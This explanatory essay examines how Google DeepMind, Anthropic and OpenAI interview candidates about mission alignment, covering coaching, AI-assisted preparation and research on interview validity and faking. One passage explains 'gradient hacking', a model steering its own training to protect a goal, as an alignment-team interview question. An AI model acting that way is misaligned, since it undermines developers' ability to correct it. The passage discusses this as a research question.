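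Google DeepMind's stated mission has become easier to agree with. *Flexible collaboration*, an older copy of its careers page, describes the company as a scientific community committed to "solving intelligence". The version online in November 2026, *Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity*, asks for people "who share our drive" to build breakthrough AI systems safely and responsibly. A candidate for a payroll job could agree with the newer version without having an opinion on whether a company can solve intelligence.

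This may not reflect a deliberate change in whom DeepMind wants, because nobody seems to be checking the page's text closely. It still names co-founder Demis Hassabis as chief executive, although The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind* shows that he had been replaced. Some job adverts do refer to AGI. One from October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Philosophy and Human Values, DeepMind*, is for a philosopher to help find the path to "positive" AGI futures, but AGI is the subject of that job. Google is also hiring for a new team that will build tests for AI coding agents, and said it would judge applicants on how they think and build (Kanchwala, 2026, *'No Degree Needed'*).

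### Did the culture interview survive the merger?

DeepMind used to describe a culture interview on its website. In *Applying for technical roles*, Behbahani, Parkyn and Rosca answered questions from a network for women in machine learning. Behbahani, a research scientist, recalled first having a chat with the recruitment team, partly about her motivation for applying. Technical interviews followed, then half-hour conversations with researchers. In the fourth and last phase, a "culture interview", the recruitment team discussed DeepMind's culture and mission with her. She advised candidates to think about how their career goals could fit within the mission.

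An intern who joined the ethics and society team described something similar in Glassdoor's *ETHICS AND SOCIETY INTERN Interview* (2022). After interviews with HR, team members and the team lead, the intern met "the culture team to test your cultural fit". The only question the intern reported was what they would do as team lead, and it could have come from any of the rounds.

In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI lab. The culture interview continued for at least a few months after the merger. A candidate who interviewed that August reported on Glassdoor that "culture fit" was one of five interviews. Another candidate, who managed a machine learning team at Amazon Music, posted preparation notes titled *Initial Interview with a Recruiter*. They describe a 30-minute non-technical interview with a "People & Culture Partner" about working style, career aspirations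 and what matters to the candidate in a job and a company. The notes are undated but mention AlphaDev, which DeepMind announced in June 2023, so the candidate was probably preparing after the merger.

The evidence since then is weaker. An undated IGotAnOffer guide for research engineers places a conversation with a People and Culture partner in the final round and lists "why you want to join DeepMind" as a typical topic. The guide mentions Gemini, so it is also from after the merger. But at least one passage is careless. It tells applicants not to cite "the culture memo" in their résumés but never explains what the memo is, and the advice may be left over from a guide to another company.

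A candidate who interviewed in April 2026 mentions no culture interview on the same Glassdoor page. That isn't strong evidence that DeepMind has dropped it, because the candidate describes only a 15-minute recruiter's call and a conversation with the hiring manager, and may never have reached the final round. On Glassdoor, someone who interviewed in London in December 2025 recalled three questions, including how they communicate with senior stakeholders and whether a project had ever gone wrong, but none about the mission.

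DeepMind therefore probably still holds a culture interview for some jobs, but there is no good evidence that every candidate has one, as every candidate at Anthropic does. DeepMind asks everyone it interviews to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which may be one reason detailed accounts are scarce. OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's approach in October 2026, when it began piloting a separate "mission interview" for marketing and human resources jobs (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI is piloting a 'mission interview' for candidates*).

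Google DeepMind's interviewer is a People and Culture Partner, an HR professional who, according to an advert for the role, coaches senior leaders and advises on how to organise teams. Anthropic instead nominates employees to conduct its culture interviews. An HR partner who meets many candidates may be good at comparing them, but would have more trouble judging whether a researcher's view of AI risk was well informed. The interview lasts 30 minutes and also has to cover working style and career plans, so the mission might get ten minutes.

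### Googleyness

Google calls cultural fit "Googleyness". According to IGotAnOffer's guide, the company has gradually come to present it as "culture add", meaning what a candidate would bring to the culture. A former Google engineer quoted in the guide says that any interviewer can leave good or bad feedback on it, and that it is "constantly being evaluated". Even in a coding interview, a candidate who solves the problem but sneers at the interviewer's hint could lose credit for Googleyness.

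Googleyness doesn't require any of the three beliefs recruiters can mean by mission alignment. A friendly, curious engineer could do very well on it while thinking AGI is a fantasy. Someone who has worried about AI for ten years could still do badly by being rude.

It isn't clear how much Googleyness counts at DeepMind. DeepMind doesn't use the word in its guide, and it tells applicants that DeepMind and Google have different hiring teams. Exponent also reports that DeepMind hires product managers independently of Google. IGotAnOffer agrees that the processes are separate, but says DeepMind's interviewers use the same broad feedback structure as Google's. They fill in a standard form, with a recommendation from "Strong no hire" to "Strong hire", and a hiring committee outside the team reviews the forms. Design Gurus' *What Is the Google DeepMind Interview Process Like?* also describes a committee,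 which it says takes three to four weeks. If these two accounts are right, a culture interviewer's doubts would appear in one of several forms, and the committee reading them would never have met the candidate.

Interns are the most likely to be judged by Google's criteria, because Google's recruiting team manages all of DeepMind's internships. Someone applying for an ethics internship today might therefore never meet the culture team that interviewed the 2022 ethics intern.

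Google's influence on hiring for other jobs may be growing. In April 2026, Google DeepMind announced on its careers page that its vacancies were moving to Google's careers site, and the philosophy job was listed there by October. The move doesn't necessarily change the interviews, but the philosophy advert sits under a menu linking to Google's "How we hire" page, so a candidate could easily prepare for Google's process instead of DeepMind's.

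DeepMind promises to evaluate everyone "fairly and consistently", and one candidate on Glassdoor found the interviews "very structured and routined". Exponent, however, found that product manager interviews were not yet fully standardised, mainly because DeepMind was still changing. The interviews may be more consistent for some jobs than for others.

### A direct question about AGI

The Amazon manager's preparation notes end with a long list of interview questions, nearly all about statistics and programming. One entry instead describes an interviewer who asked whether the candidate had "ideological objections" to working at Google, "if I believed the AGI would ever be achieved", and whether AGI was dangerous to humans.

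This is more direct than anything candidates have reported from OpenAI or Anthropic, but it is poor evidence of DeepMind's current practice. The manager probably copied the entry from someone else's account, because it describes a third stage that had already happened, and the manager was still preparing for the recruiter's call. That interview could have happened at any time after Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The entry also doesn't record what the candidate said about AGI or whether DeepMind made an offer.

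The interviewer did at least ask separately about belief in AGI and concern about its dangers. The hospital engineer could have answered that AGI might come in forty years and that software can hurt people long before then. The researcher who thinks talk of danger is overblown could have said that AGI was three years away and would probably be fine. Nothing in the account suggests which answer the interviewer would have preferred.

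DeepMind's leaders were themselves unsure when AGI would arrive. In *DeepMind* (2022), a collection of excerpts from the company's podcast, co-founder Shane Legg gave about even odds that it would arrive by around 2030, and said that if it took longer than a decade, it might take "three decades or so". Hassabis said he wouldn't be surprised to see it in "the next decade or two". They also employed people who disagreed about how to build it. David Silver, a senior researcher, believed that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, could lead all the way to AGI. Raia Hadsell, the director of robotics, questioned where suitable rewards would come from. An interviewer who rejected every candidate with doubts about the date or the method would have applied a stricter standard than the company's leaders did.

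### When AGI was a fringe idea

Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 with the mission of solving intelligence by developing AGI, according to TIME. Legg recalled on the podcast that the idea was then "lunatic fringe", and that people in the field would roll their eyes and walk away. Even Hassabis could find it awkward to state the goal in public. A profile republished by the Society of Petroleum Engineers describes him pausing on stage in San Francisco in August 2010 before managing to say "AGI".

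DeepMind's founders looked for their first funding among people who already took the idea seriously. Legg brought Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, which *Book Review*, millicosm's review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, calls "a convention for believers". There they met Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel.

It's much less clear how DeepMind's founders judged their first employees. No public account seems to describe them asking early recruits whether they believed in AGI, or turning anyone away for doubting it. As at OpenAI five years later, the founders may not have needed to ask, because joining was a risk. But some early employees may just have wanted an interesting job in London.

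Asking candidates about the mission became more useful once DeepMind was successful. Legg said that some of the people who had walked away from him applied for jobs at DeepMind years later. He didn't say how many there were or whether DeepMind hired them. Someone who scoffed in 2010 and applied in 2018 might have changed their mind after seeing what the company's systems could do, or might have been attracted by the pay. An interviewer might be able to tell which by asking what changed their mind and when, but not by asking "do you believe in AGI?"

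By 2018, DeepMind was asking at least some candidates about their motives in interviews. In Glassdoor's *Assistant Programmer Manager Interview* (2018), a programme manager who interviewed in London listed the question "Why do you want to join DeepMind?" The founders could still learn much more about people they already knew. In 2019, Legg recruited Marcus Hutter, who had supervised his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, so he presumably already knew Hutter's views on AGI.

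### The AGI safety team

DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team works on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, so it has more reason than most employers to ask what candidates think about the subject. When it advertised for scientists and engineers in February 2025, it said it would look for an understanding of the basic motivation for alignment research and an ability to reason about AI systems that don't exist yet. Candidates didn't need to have read hundreds of papers and blog posts about alignment, or to have a plan for solving the whole problem.

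A candidate can understand the motivation without sharing it. The payroll manager could explain that a model trained to please its users might learn to hide its mistakes, and that this would matter much more if the model ran a power grid, but add that she thought it was unlikely to happen. She would still meet that criterion as the team worded it.

The team also gave the sample question of whether an AI assistant would "gradient hack" if it learned about its own training process. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers inside a model to bring its behaviour closer to what the developers want, and the gradient shows which way to adjust each number. A model that gradient hacks behaves in a way that influences these adjustments, perhaps to protect a goal that training would otherwise remove. The team said the question was too loosely specified to have a correct answer, and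 that candidates were welcome to ask what the term meant.

The hospital engineer might start by asking what goals the assistant has. If its only goal is to help the person it is talking to, it may have no reason to influence how training will change it. If it also has the goal of people getting help in the future, it might try to stop training from weakening that goal. She could then ask whether the assistant can tell training from ordinary use, and whether it could predict how one answer would change billions of numbers. She might conclude that gradient hacking is unlikely with current methods, then suggest an experiment that could prove her wrong.

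Suppose another candidate immediately answers yes, because AI is dangerous, but can't describe how the assistant would do it. An interviewer following the team's criteria should prefer her to him, even though he expressed more concern about AI, and also to a candidate who said no just as quickly. The question therefore tests reasoning rather than agreement. With Anthropic's share-price question, a candidate can guess which answer the company would like, but a candidate who correctly guessed the interviewer's opinion here would still need to come up with an argument.

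Similarly, an OpenAI representative told Forlini that the company's new mission interview has no "right" answer and that scepticism is welcome. That is harder to guarantee for questions about the company's own mission, which the interviewer has chosen to work for, than for questions about whether a hypothetical assistant would gradient hack, in which few people have a personal stake.

Even so, the test isn't completely neutral. A candidate who dismisses the scenario as science fiction will have little reasoning to show, although that may be a fair reason to reject them if the job consists largely of such scenarios. A candidate who has argued about gradient hacking online for years will find the question easier, whatever the team says about background reading. Interviewers can also mistake agreement for good reasoning, since an argument tends to seem stronger to people who already accept its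 conclusion.

Rohin Shah, who leads the team, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that catastrophic misalignment, in which AI causes a disaster by pursuing goals nobody intended, was plausible but unlikely. It would be odd for him to demand more alarm from applicants than he feels himself. He probably doesn't have to check that applicants are concerned at all either, because the team presented the work mainly as a way to make AGI safer, and people who saw no danger would have had little reason to apply.

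By August 2026, the team was also encouraging applicants to fill in a special form alongside the usual application, which gave it another way to see how they think, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Team Tells Job Seekers Its HR Filters Are Unreliable* (2026), a story from Bloomberg. The team warned of a "non-trivial probability" that the company's system would wrongly screen out their CVs. A DeepMind spokesperson denied that this happened, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌推销AI筛简历，内部团队先“造反* (2026), a Chinese report on the same story, and said that the form took CVs past the recruiters and straight to the team, but that there was no shortcut to a job. On the form, the team warned that humans would read the answers and were tired of identical ones written by AI.

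The form should help candidates whose good reasoning about alignment might be missed by a general recruiter. But the team explained the form in a document it asked people not to share widely. Applicants who saw that document probably tended to know someone in AI safety already, which would give them an advantage over equally good engineers who had never met anyone in the field.

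## How candidates prepare, and what labs allow

Candidates can practise for a frontier lab's questions about values with a paid coach or with the lab's own chatbot. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all let applicants prepare with AI. None of them seems to have a public rule about paid coaching.

### What coaching costs

Some candidates spend thousands of dollars on private coaching or on mock interviews with engineers from top AI companies, according to a 2026 Bloomberg report that Mills cites. Aline Lerner, who founded the coaching firm interviewing.io, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars makes sense if it leads to a salary that is $200,000 higher.

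Cheaper coaching is easy to find. Pelaez says three or four sessions at IGotAnOffer cost about $500. Exponent's *Deconstructing interviews at AI companies* advertises three one-hour mock interviews with one coach for $675, or five for $999. At the five-session rate, $3,000 would buy 15 hours of practice, so the candidates Bloomberg describes are either practising a great deal or paying more for coaches with inside knowledge.

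Lerner's calculation leaves out the chance that coaching makes no difference. Suppose $3,000 of coaching raises a candidate's chance of an offer from 10% to 15%, and the job pays $200,000 a year more than her present one. The coaching is then worth an average of $10,000 to her in the first year. That is still a good deal, but she gets back about three times what she spent instead of 67 times. Pelaez claims a 100-fold return by comparing the $500 with a $50,000 rise in yearly pay, which assumes that every client gets the job and that none would have got it without help.

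Coaching might also help people who would have been hired anyway. OpenAI often gives senior and staff candidates the same interviews and decides their level at the end, according to Exponent, so a better performance could lead to a more senior job.

Mills treats the spending as a sign that candidates expect high salaries and valuable shares. They have some reason to expect this. Fore cites an estimate that Anthropic's flotation left 598 employees, not counting the founders, with more than $100 million each, though someone who joins now can't expect anything similar. But a candidate who cares deeply about AI safety also has a good reason to hire a coach, since she may get only one chance at the job she thinks matters most. So although the spending shows how much people want these jobs, it is weak evidence of their motives.

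### Who the coaches are

Many of the coaches have never worked at a frontier lab, as far as their profiles show. Pelaez quotes two coaches on Anthropic, a former head of product development at Amazon and a former product director at Meta, and both have coached Anthropic candidates. The Exponent coach is an engineering manager at eBay who previously worked at Microsoft, Zynga and Apple. These coaches can teach someone to tell a story clearly, but they probably learned about labs' values questions from clients and published guides.

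Some current lab employees coach candidates. For example, interviewing.io advertises sessions with an Anthropic engineer in *Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions*. Exponent credits its OpenAI guide partly to "people who conduct its interviews", but doesn't name them or say whether they still work at OpenAI.

Even a real insider may not know much about the values interview. Anthropic nominates particular employees to conduct its culture interview, so an engineer who has given 100 coding interviews may have been in only one culture interview, as a candidate. An employee who does conduct them would be a much better coach but would have a conflict of interest, because they would be selling practice for an interview they help to assess.

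Coaches also depend on candidates to tell them the questions. Google asks candidates to keep interview questions confidential, and Google DeepMind has them sign a non-disclosure agreement. A detailed guide to either company's interviews may therefore rely on someone having broken confidentiality.

### What the guides teach

The guides give fairly consistent advice about values, telling candidates to read what the company has published, criticise it a little, and describe a time they were wrong. Exponent recommends reading OpenAI's Charter and a few recent posts from its research blog, so that candidates can "speak to specifics". For Anthropic, Pelaez suggests pointing out risks, such as trade-offs between speed and safety. Exponent tells Anthropic candidates to collect stories about failures, difficult feedback and decisions they now doubt, and warns that preparing only positive stories is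 a common mistake.

A candidate who followed this advice might say that he has read Anthropic's essay on its views about AI safety, thinks the company releases models too quickly, and once had to withdraw a product after ignoring a tester's warning. These answers could all be true, but an interviewer who has heard similar ones from four other candidates that week can't treat the criticism as strong evidence of independence or the confession as strong evidence of humility.

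The guides also teach candidates to seem unrehearsed, even while recommending rehearsal. Pelaez warns that memorised stories can backfire and that appearing "too perfect" can be a red flag. The same guide recommends practising with a timer until the background to a story takes 30 seconds or less, and using the firm's own five-part framework (situation, problem, solution, impact, learning). Exponent tells candidates to discuss discomfort without turning it into a polished narrative, then to build a bank of such stories and practise the conversations.

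None of this is good evidence of what the labs reward. Pelaez attributes the warning about memorised stories to "some reports", and Google DeepMind actually recommends the STAR method. The labs may not always have a standard for the guides to describe. Exponent claims that OpenAI gives its interviewers no question bank or formal training, and that many reuse questions from their previous employers. If that is right, a guide to OpenAI's interviews mostly describes the habits of the interviewers its sources met.

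Some of the advice is also out of date. In 2026, Exponent's OpenAI guide still presented the company's 2023 values as current and said that "those words show up in the interviews too". A reader could therefore prepare to be "intense and scrappy", although OpenAI has since asked for humility.

The guides can also miss important questions. IGotAnOffer last updated Pelaez's guide in May 2026, when interviewers were apparently already asking Anthropic's question about safety and the share price, but the guide's long list of sample questions doesn't include it. Exponent's guide to Anthropic's culture doesn't list it either. A candidate who had paid for either firm's help that spring might have faced the question unprepared.

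### Anthropic's change of mind about AI

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic asked people not to use AI assistants at all when applying, partly so it could judge their motives directly. Burleigh (2025), in *Anthropic issues ironic warning to job applicants*, found the request in all of Anthropic's roughly 200 job postings that May. Applicants had to tick yes or no to the policy before reaching the question "Why Anthropic?". A spokesperson said the company was open to changing the policy as AI improved.

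Anthropic changed the policy within two months. Its current guidance, dated 10 July 2025, tells applicants to write the first draft of their answers themselves and then use Claude to refine it. Anthropic says that its staff use Claude every day and that it wants people who are good at working with Claude. This is a sensible reason to welcome AI, but it doesn't explain why the company became less worried about judging applicants' motives.

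Burleigh (2025), in *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn*, suggests other reasons for the change: the ban was hard to police, the new policy gets applicants using Anthropic's product, and allowing AI seems only fair when the company uses Claude in its own hiring. The first reason is probably the strongest. If Anthropic can't detect AI use, a ban leaves honest applicants with rougher answers than people who ignore it, which is bad for a company that wants to hire honest people.

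The new policy still depends on applicants' honesty, because a reader sees only the finished answer. Anthropic forbids applicants from asking Claude to write their application answers but lets them ask it to review a response for "clarity and flow". After three rounds of suggestions, little of the first draft may remain. Anthropic also recommends "What does Anthropic value in candidates based on their public information?" as a prompt for interview preparation. Candidates would learn from the reply which motives the company hopes to hear about.

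### What each lab allows

| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written application | Write a first draft, then refine it with Claude | A senior recruiter advises having ChatGPT improve a draft | Interview guide gives no rule |
| Preparing for interviews | Encourages AI, including to practise answers | Encourages AI, including spoken practice | Allows AI |
| Take-home tests and other tasks | No AI unless told otherwise | Advice to applicants gives no rule | No AI unless told otherwise |
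| Live interviews | No AI unless told otherwise | Advice to applicants gives no rule | No AI unless told otherwise |

Separate rules for preparation and live interviews are not unique to AI labs. *AI interview guidance* from BlackRock, an investment company, lets applicants use AI to brainstorm questions and practise STAR answers, but not during live interviews. Google DeepMind also points candidates to Interview Warmup, a Google practice tool.

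OpenAI is the most enthusiastic of the three about rehearsal. In its July 2025 advice sheet, it suggests that candidates practise the questions they expect with ChatGPT's voice mode. Selena Ma, who runs the company's recruiting programmes, described doing this for her own OpenAI interviews in OpenAI's recorded talk *Get Hired Using ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT drew up a three-week plan. Ma told it unedited stories from her career and had it ask questions until each story fitted the STAR method. The night before the interviews, she told ChatGPT she was nervous, and it replied that she was ready. Afterwards she felt that she had "nailed it", and OpenAI hired her.

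Ma was rehearsing true stories, which is hard to object to. She warned listeners not to lie on their résumés or paste in unedited ChatGPT text, and suggested giving ChatGPT samples of their own writing so that the text keeps their voice. But someone with a false story could follow the same three-week plan and sound just as calm.

She also recommended having ChatGPT ask 20 questions to help people discover their passions. A nurse who has never put her worries about medical chatbots into words might learn something true about herself this way. Another applicant might come away with a motive that sounds right but that he didn't have an hour earlier, and sincerely believe it by the time of the interview.

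Practicing with AI narrows the gap between candidates who can afford a coach and those who can't. Lenny's Newsletter, for example, offers readers an interview coach that runs on Claude Code and is based on techniques that job seekers said had worked for them.

### From written answers to follow-up questions

A specific, well-written answer to "Why Anthropic?" used to be modest evidence of interest, because it took an hour or two of reading and writing. A chatbot can now do both in under a minute. Burleigh reports that around 74% of hiring managers in a 2024 survey said they could spot AI in an application, but this is their own assessment, and they don't find out about the applications that fooled them.

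Recruiters also have less time to read each application. In *The AI Hiring Doom Loop*, Bronsdon (2026) interviewed Daniel Chait, who runs Greenhouse, the hiring platform that hosts Anthropic's job board. Chait said applications had more than tripled, rising 239%. Ma said a recruiter at OpenAI may spend 30 seconds to a minute on a résumé.

A written answer can still rule out applicants who put little effort into it, and it gives an interviewer something to ask about. Suppose the hospital engineer writes that finding a fault in patient-sorting software made her want to work on AI safety. Another applicant submits a similar, equally convincing story that a chatbot made up. The interviewer then asks each of them how far down the list the older patients were, who argued against delaying the release, and what they would have done if their own tests had found nothing wrong. The engineer can answer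 from memory or say she has forgotten the exact figure, while the other applicant has to invent details that stay consistent with each other.

The interviewer could also ask whether she would still have held back the software if the hospital had been turning patients away that month. She probably hasn't prepared for this, so her answer shows how she weighs one harm against another. Exponent reports that OpenAI's interviewers often do something similar by asking candidates to apply an idea to the company's own business on the spot. In Northeastern University's *Google’s AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026), a recruiter tells a candidate that one round was the most informative because nobody could rehearse it.

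Follow-up questions are better at testing whether a story is true than at testing why someone wants the job. The hospital engineer could answer questions about her story just as well if she were applying mainly for the shares. Candidates can also practise follow-ups by telling a chatbot to play a suspicious interviewer, although its questions may differ from the real interviewer's.

Mission and values interviews could soon count for more. *Anthropic hiring manager says he stopped giving coding interviews* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the manager dropped them because Claude is better at them than the candidates are. If other managers do the same, they will have to rely more on what candidates say about their work and their reasons for applying.

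That makes cheating in live interviews a bigger problem. Job seekers were already using AI tools to supply answers during video interviews in early 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Job seekers turn to AI tools to gain a competitive edge* (2025), and a tool that processes the interview audio can also suggest answers to follow-up questions. OpenAI's offer to hold final interviews in person gives little protection, since candidates who rely on these tools would presumably choose to interview remotely.

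## What research says about measuring commitment in an interview

For decades, psychologists have compared interviewers' judgments of candidates with the candidates' later job performance. Interviews predict performance, though not very well, and they predict it better when every candidate gets the same questions. None of the studies below measured commitment to AI safety, so they are better evidence about the labs' interview methods than about the results of those interviews.

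### How accurate interviews are

Researchers measure an interview's accuracy with a validity coefficient, the correlation between candidates' interview scores and a later outcome, usually job performance. The coefficient is 0 if the scores don't help predict the outcome and 1 if they predict it perfectly. Suppose a company hires 200 applicants regardless of their scores and a year later divides them into 100 better and 100 worse performers. With a coefficient of 0, about 50 of the 100 highest scorers will be among the better performers, as expected by chance. At 0.19 the number rises to about 56, and at 0.42 to about 64.

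Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, give those two coefficients as the averages for unstructured and structured interviews. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on the same scale. The team first published the estimates in 2022, after re-examining earlier reviews that pooled many studies. Structured interviews were the best single predictor of performance, slightly ahead of job knowledge tests (0.40) and well ahead of work samples (0.33).

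A widely cited review from 1998 gave higher figures, 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. Much of the gap comes from a statistical correction. A company can rate the work only of people it hired, who usually differ from one another less than applicants do. This makes an interview look less accurate than it is, so researchers adjusted their results upwards. Sackett and colleagues argue that they adjusted too far, because about 80% of the studies tested current employees the company had chosen by other means.

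Some psychologists are more optimistic. Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Selection tests work better than we think they do* that researchers misread job performance ratings when they overlook the different things that affect them. *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (Wingate, Bourdage and Steel, 2025), a newer review of interviews, covered more than 30,000 people. According to Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us* (2024), interviews explained 9% of the variation in performance. That corresponds to a coefficient of 0.30, which is between Sackett and colleagues' two averages.

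Validity also varies widely around these averages. Sackett and colleagues estimate that about one structured interview in ten has a validity below 0.18, which is lower than that of a typical unstructured interview. They also estimate that about one unstructured interview in ten has no validity.

Anthropic's culture interview has suggested questions, so it probably falls between a structured and an unstructured interview, though it isn't clear whether interviewers share a scoring scale. If Exponent is right that OpenAI gives its interviewers no question bank, OpenAI's questions about motives are closer to the unstructured type.

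Even an accurate interview may not measure what the interviewer thinks it does. *Identification and Meta-analytic Assessment of Psychological Constructs Measured in Employment Interviews* analysed 338 ratings from 47 studies and found that interviewers most often rated basic personality and social skills. A candidate could therefore score high on commitment, and later do well at work, because she is warm and articulate. *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994) pooled results from 86,311 people and found that interviews about imagined work situations predicted performance best and interviews about psychological traits predicted it worst. A conversation about someone's motives sounds more like an interview about traits.

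### Values predict who stays

A mission interview partly tests person-organisation fit, the psychologists' term for the match between a worker's values and an employer's. *The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making* (Arthur, Bell and colleagues, 2006) pooled existing research and found a correlation of only 0.15 between fit and job performance, from 36 results covering 5,377 people. The correlation between fit and staying in the job was higher, at 0.24, from eight results covering 2,476 people.

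Some of those studies measured other kinds of fit, such as shared goals. When Arthur and colleagues looked only at values, the figure for performance hardly changed (0.14), but the figure for staying rose to 0.38, based on just five results. Fit also predicted helping colleagues and supporting the organisation (0.22) better than it predicted doing the job's core tasks (0.10). Hoffman and Woehr (2006), in *A quantitative review of the relationship between person–organization fit and behavioral outcomes*, likewise found weak to moderate relationships. A lab could reasonably ask about values in the hope of keeping people longer, but it has little reason to expect better job performance.

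These figures may be too low or too high for a mission interview, because every performance study that Arthur and colleagues found measured the fit of people who already had the job. Workers who fitted badly may have left before the researchers arrived, which would make fit look less important than it is. But employees describing their values to a researcher have less reason to exaggerate than applicants do, which could make the figures too high. Arthur and colleagues mention an earlier review suggesting that structured interviews about fit may predict performance, but it covered only four studies. They question the use of fit in hiring unless the employer has tested it on its own staff.

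Staying is also an odd measure of commitment at an AI lab. In a study of turnover, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, would count as a poor fit, though Coxon may have cared more about safety than many colleagues who stayed. A researcher who no longer believed in the mission but stayed to receive his shares would count as a success.

### Most candidates fake a little

Faking means shaping answers to match what the interviewer wants instead of what is true. Levashina and Campion (2007), in *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview*, developed a questionnaire about faking and gave it to several groups of American undergraduates. They drew their list of faking behaviours partly from popular books on interview preparation, so they would probably recognise some of the advice in today's coaching guides.

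In one of their studies, 85 students filled in the questionnaire anonymously within 24 hours of a real interview. About 91% admitted to exaggerating their fit to some extent, and 95% to pretending to share the interviewer's opinions. These kinds of faking matter most in a mission interview. Outright invention was less common, but three-quarters had made something up, and a third had borrowed someone else's experiences or accomplishments.

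Most of them didn't do it much. On a scale where 1 meant "to no extent" and 2 "to a little extent", the averages were 2.3 for exaggerating fit, 2.5 for conforming to opinions and 1.8 for inventing. The 95% includes anyone who nodded along to a single remark they disagreed with.

Faking also seemed to improve students' chances. Levashina and Campion estimated that a typical student who made up experiences or skills to a little extent had a 77% chance of getting another interview or an offer, compared with 31% for one who didn't. They warn that accounting for other influences could change the estimates, and the sample was small, at 85 students.

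They then used mock interviews with 151 students to test whether the type of question affects faking. Some students described a time they had met opposition to a good idea, and others imagined such a situation. Those who answered hypothetical questions faked more on average (1.83 against 1.62 on the same scale), mainly by embellishing and by agreeing with the interviewer. The groups did not differ reliably in outright invention. These results modestly favor Anthropic's question about a real moral quandary over its question about the share price.

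Levashina and Campion expected follow-up questions to reduce faking, but faking averaged 1.91 with follow-ups and 1.52 without. Students later said they took the follow-ups as hints about what the interviewer considered important. But the interviewers used standard prompts such as "Why?" and "Could you please elaborate?", which give a candidate room to improve a story and don't check whether any of it is true. Asking the hospital engineer how far down the list the older patients were would request a specific fact. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) recommends follow-ups about a candidate's own decisions, as better evidence of whose reasoning an answer contains. That is plausible, but the 2007 experiment didn't test it.

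Hypothetical questions can work well if the right answer isn't obvious. Oostrom, Melchers and colleagues describe the standard design as a work dilemma in which candidates can't easily tell what the employer wants, and cite average validities of 0.41 to 0.47 for predicting performance. Anthropic's share-price question doesn't meet this standard because its answer is easy to guess. An interviewer could instead describe a new model that sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, though less often than the model it would replace, and ask whether to delay the release. A candidate who only wants to please would have to guess whether the interviewer worries more about the harm from releasing the new model or the harm from keeping the old one in use.

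In an earlier paper, *A Model of Faking Likelihood in the Employment Interview*, Levashina and Campion argue that faking depends on a candidate's ability, willingness and opportunity to do it. All three are probably greater for a coached applicant to a frontier lab than for a student in a mock interview. The applicant has practised, stands to gain shares that could be worth a lot of money, and is asked about feelings that nobody can check.

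### Interviewers who look for themselves

Good evidence supports Daniela Amodei's worry about hiring on "vibes". For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), Rivera interviewed 120 people who hired for elite banks, law firms and consulting firms, and spent nine months in one firm's recruiting department. More than half of the interviewees called "fit" the most important criterion at the interview stage, ahead of analytical thinking and communication. They mostly used "fit" to mean hobbies, background and manner, rather than values at work.

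Rivera showed evaluators invented résumés, including one from a candidate who liked lacrosse, squash and rowing. A hiring manager at a self-described "rough and tumble" law firm rejected him because of those sports, while one at an investment bank chose him partly because of them. About four-fifths of the evaluators asked themselves whether they would enjoy being stuck in an airport with a candidate. Most interviewers had little training, and one lawyer said that you use yourself to measure fit "because that's all you have to go on".

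Rivera couldn't sit in on interviews at the firm and had to rely on what interviewers said afterwards. The study also doesn't compare the later performance of people who fitted and people who didn't. These firms mainly wanted colleagues who were pleasant company on late nights, whereas the AI labs have written values, so a hobby such as squash probably matters less at Anthropic.

But similarity can take other forms. An interviewer who first read about AI risk on a particular forum may warm to a candidate who did the same, and mistake that for shared commitment. Anthropic's use of nominated employees doesn't prevent this, especially if the nominees are typical of its culture. DeepMind's HR partners may have less in common with researchers and so be less prone to this mistake.

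Structure probably also narrows the gap between White and Black candidates' scores. Sackett and colleagues put the average gap at 0.23 standard deviations in structured interviews and 0.32 in unstructured ones.

### Warnings and AI-assisted answers

Labs can't easily stop candidates from faking by telling them not to. *Thou Shalt not Lie! Exploring and testing countermeasures against faking intentions* reports three experiments in which no countermeasure reduced faking and warnings partly put applicants off.

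Warnings against AI look more promising. Robie, Wingate and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments*, surveyed 5,675 applicants in 2024 and 3,356 in 2025 who had taken a standard pre-hire test. Fewer than 3% of the first group admitted to using generative AI on its own, though up to 19% reported combining it with tools such as search engines. Admitted use rose in 2025. In both years, applicants who had seen a warning reported less AI use, but they may only have been less willing to admit it. The study also covered written assessments rather than live conversations about values.

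Interviewers don't seem to be good at catching either problem. According to *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous*, human interviewers had difficulty detecting deception in both live and recorded video interviews. In the survey behind *Four Years of GenAI* (2026), only 27% of hiring professionals were very or extremely confident that they could tell AI-assisted work from a candidate's own skill. In an earlier survey, 74% of hiring managers said they could spot AI in applications. The newer survey may have been very small, since its percentages could come from as few as 11 responses.

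Candidates may also behave differently when no human is listening. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) describes applicants in AI-run interviews who planted keywords, memorised scripts or read from ChatGPT. Anthropic and DeepMind both have a person ask about values, so a candidate who recites a script may get a reply they didn't prepare for.

### What coaching could do to the results

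Coaching can lower the share of committed people among those who pass an interview. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants are committed to the mission, and 80% of them pass, along with 20% of the other 40. Then 48 committed and 8 uncommitted applicants pass, so about 86% of those who pass are committed. If coaching raises the pass rate of the uncommitted applicants to 50%, 20 of them pass, and the committed share falls to about 71%.

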